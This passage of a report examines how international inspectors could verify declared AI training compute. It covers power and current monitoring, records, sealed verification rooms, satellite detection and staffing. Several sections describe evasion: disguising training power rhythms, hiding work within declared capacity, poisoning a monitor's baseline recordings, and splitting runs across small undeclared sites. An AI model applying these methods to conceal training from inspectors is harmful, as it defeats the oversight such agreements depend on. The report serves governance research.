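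The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise the rhythm. The most successful, varying the amount of work in each step, hid up to 73% of five-minute periods but only 13% of runs observed for a full day. It also required 93% to 267% more computation, so the ten-hour run in the example would take between 19 and 36 hours. But these results come from a computer model of a data center in which one training run uses most of the power. A run on a small share of the chips would presumably be harder to pick out.

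The same three researchers were more pessimistic about how much computation a power meter could rule out. For *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they measured A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, and found that the energy an operation uses varies widely with the type of number and the settings. An owner could run the declared work in a way that uses less energy and put the energy saved toward hidden work. With a deliberately chosen schedule, the owner could hide work equal to at least 41% of the chips' declared capacity. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the owner could hide at most 5.9%.

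This is a great improvement, but it would not be enough at a large site. If the same percentage applied to H100s, 5.9% of the peak capacity of 71,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. At the 1,000-chip site it would take more than six months, so the meter could be useful there.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, got the best results by measuring the electric current drawn by a single chip up close. The method records the current while the chip does permitted work, then looks for anything that does not resemble the recording. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds. Earlier methods, which learned to recognize training from examples, caught as little as 43% of some kinds of disguised training.

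The monitor raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. That is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate 71,000 chips would set off more than 190,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also depends on the initial recordings containing only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor no longer detected one kind of hidden training. It still recognized undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have thought it was working.

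### What works today

| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, reading serial numbers | Which chips are there that day | Usable now |
| Comparing power and cooling with the declaration | Large numbers of unlisted chips | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Searching for hidden rooms | Chips outside the declared halls | Usable now |
| Slowing the links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
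| Comparing records with stored hashes | That nobody has rewritten them | Designed but not built |
| Repeating samples of recorded work | That the recorded jobs took place | Needs computers both sides trust |
| Recognizing training from power use | Whether chips are training a model | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Counting operations inside the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs years of development |

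Researchers disagree about whether current inspection methods are enough. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The groups differ partly because they set different requirements. Harack and colleagues want permitted work, including secret government work, to continue without being exposed. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and their draft lets inspectors keep chips switched off when no one can verify what the chips are doing, which is easy to check but expensive for the data center.

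Opinions differ even more about security features built into the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on inspectors, cables and meters for most of that time.

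*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that a determined state could get around both built-in features and external sensors until much more research is done. It suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection could provide some assurance with little preparation. An employee may know about a run that no instrument recorded, though interviews work less well if only a few loyal people know.

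### What lasts and what disappears

Once inspectors are inside, a data center is at least as hard to hide as a chemical plant, because its transformers and cooling pipes will still be there a week later. Chips are easier to move. A thousand H100s fit into 125 servers, which a few trucks could carry away. The empty racks, and far more power and cooling capacity than an emptied building needs, would still be good evidence that the site had held computers, but would not show which ones.

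The owner can copy a finished model to a small drive, delete the original and its training data within minutes, and return the chips to serving customers. Training leaves no residue on the chips comparable to the dust in a North Korean glove box, which inspectors could use to date plutonium separation years later.

Digital evidence is most likely to survive if the owner does not control it. An electricity company may have the site's power readings, and a cloud provider that rents out the chips has billing records showing who used them and for how long. Hashes held by an inspection agency would also survive, but they would be useful only if the owner still had the matching data.

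An agreement would therefore need to say how long owners must keep their records and what happens if they cannot produce them, since honest owners also lose files. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online, points out that a failed check does not reveal whether the cause was cheating, a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the inspectors' software. The draft recommends measuring honest systems' failure rate before the agreement starts and deciding in advance how an investigation should proceed. If honest sites typically lost one record in a thousand, a site that had lost more than one in a hundred would need to explain why.

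### Secrets in the machine room

A data center may contain a company's most valuable model, its customers' private conversations and a defense ministry's war plans, all on similar-looking machines. Counting chips exposes little of this. The host could turn off screens, cover labels on unrelated equipment and keep inspectors away from keyboards, and inspectors could still read serial numbers and trace cables. Chemical weapons rules similarly allow a host to shroud machines under managed access.

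Covering the screens does not help when inspectors need to know what the chips have computed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an approach in which the owner's data would never leave the site. Inspectors would choose records at random, and the owner would feed them into computers in a sealed room with no outside connection. The computers would report only what the parties had agreed on, such as whether a job counted as permitted training. The equipment would then erase its memory.

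Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the computers in the room. The owner's government would fear a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors would fear a machine rigged to always show compliance. The draft proposes repeating the check on machines from different suppliers and comparing the results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions the option of a neutral data center that the parties would build and guard together. It also notes that the newest chips can run a program on private data without showing the data to either side, but this protection may not withstand every attack a state could carry out.

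These methods reduce what inspectors can learn by looking around. A person reading a log might notice an odd file name or a job that nobody can explain, while a sealed computer runs only the checks that negotiators thought to specify. If the methods reduced the inspectors' chance of finding a real violation from 90% to 60%, an inspection that found nothing would lower the estimated probability of a violation from 50% to 29%, rather than to 9%.

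Military work would be the hardest to accommodate. If a host closed 5% of the 100-megawatt site to inspectors, the 3,550 chips in the closed area could complete a forbidden training run in about eight days. Inspectors could accept the closed area if its chips were split into small groups joined by slow connections, or if they could leave a meter on its power supply. Otherwise they would have to count every operation those chips could have performed as possible forbidden training, and the site would fail the test every week. Putting secret military work in a separate building with few AI chips would be simpler, but a military that depends on AI might need many.

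### One run in a hundred buildings

A violator could avoid large sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results so often that they need to be in one place. In distributed training, each site trains its own full copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. If this required no extra work, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. Parshall's calculations suggest that the extra work is often small.

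None of those sites would have to be declared under MIRI's size limit. An inspector at one would find a legal number of chips and an internet connection. To establish a violation, the inspector would have to show that the chips were working with chips at other sites. Network traffic might show this if someone had recorded which addresses the site exchanged large files with. Declared sites could divide a run in the same way, each hiding an amount of computing too small to matter by itself, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across a whole country.

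The main problem for inspectors would be finding the data centers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement that would fail first. They also cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

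Parshall is more optimistic because few buildings use so much electricity so steadily. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly average above 90% of their peak. Electricity companies have found smaller loads. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, many of which probably used about as much power as 16 H100s. The provincial utility compared readings from different parts of its network and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

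The utility was looking for people who were also hiding from the government, but a government with its own secret program could give inspectors false readings. A violator could also put the chips inside a factory that used at least five times as much power as they did, and Parshall agrees that electricity readings would not reveal them there. Inspectors would then have to visit factories at random. If 100,000 buildings were suitable and 100 contained chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance of finding one. Parshall estimates that the number of visits needed in the United States would in many cases be comparable to the roughly 30,000 inspections that the country's workplace safety agency carries out each year.

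Visits on that scale would far exceed the 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's web draft. They would have to be routine, and national inspectors would probably have to do most of them. A rival government would then need some way to check the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onward, because very few factories make them. This would work better for chips made after the agreement began than for those already in people's homes.

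### Finding the inspectors

An electrician and a computer technician could do much of the chip counting and cable tracing after a short course, but judging whether a log describes a plausible training run requires someone who has trained large models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also concludes that inspectors would need specialized knowledge of AI, because they would be examining software and computing resources more than physical materials.

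Pay is one obstacle to hiring those specialists, who can earn several times what international inspectors do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how slow hiring, internal rules and pressure to balance nationalities have left posts unfilled at the European Commission's AI Office. An international inspectorate would have similar rules, and might need security checks that satisfied rival governments. Many of the best candidates would come from competitors of the companies they would inspect, giving a host a fair reason to object to them.

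An agency could manage with fewer specialists if they did not travel. Technicians could visit the sites and collect the records, while a small expert staff examined them at the trusted data center. AI systems could do some of the reading if both sides trusted them, but the systems would also have to be verified. The specialists would still need to visit occasionally. A technician who followed the instructions correctly would not have noticed that Kimpson's recording was corrupted. Detecting that would have required someone who knew what the chip was really doing during the recording.
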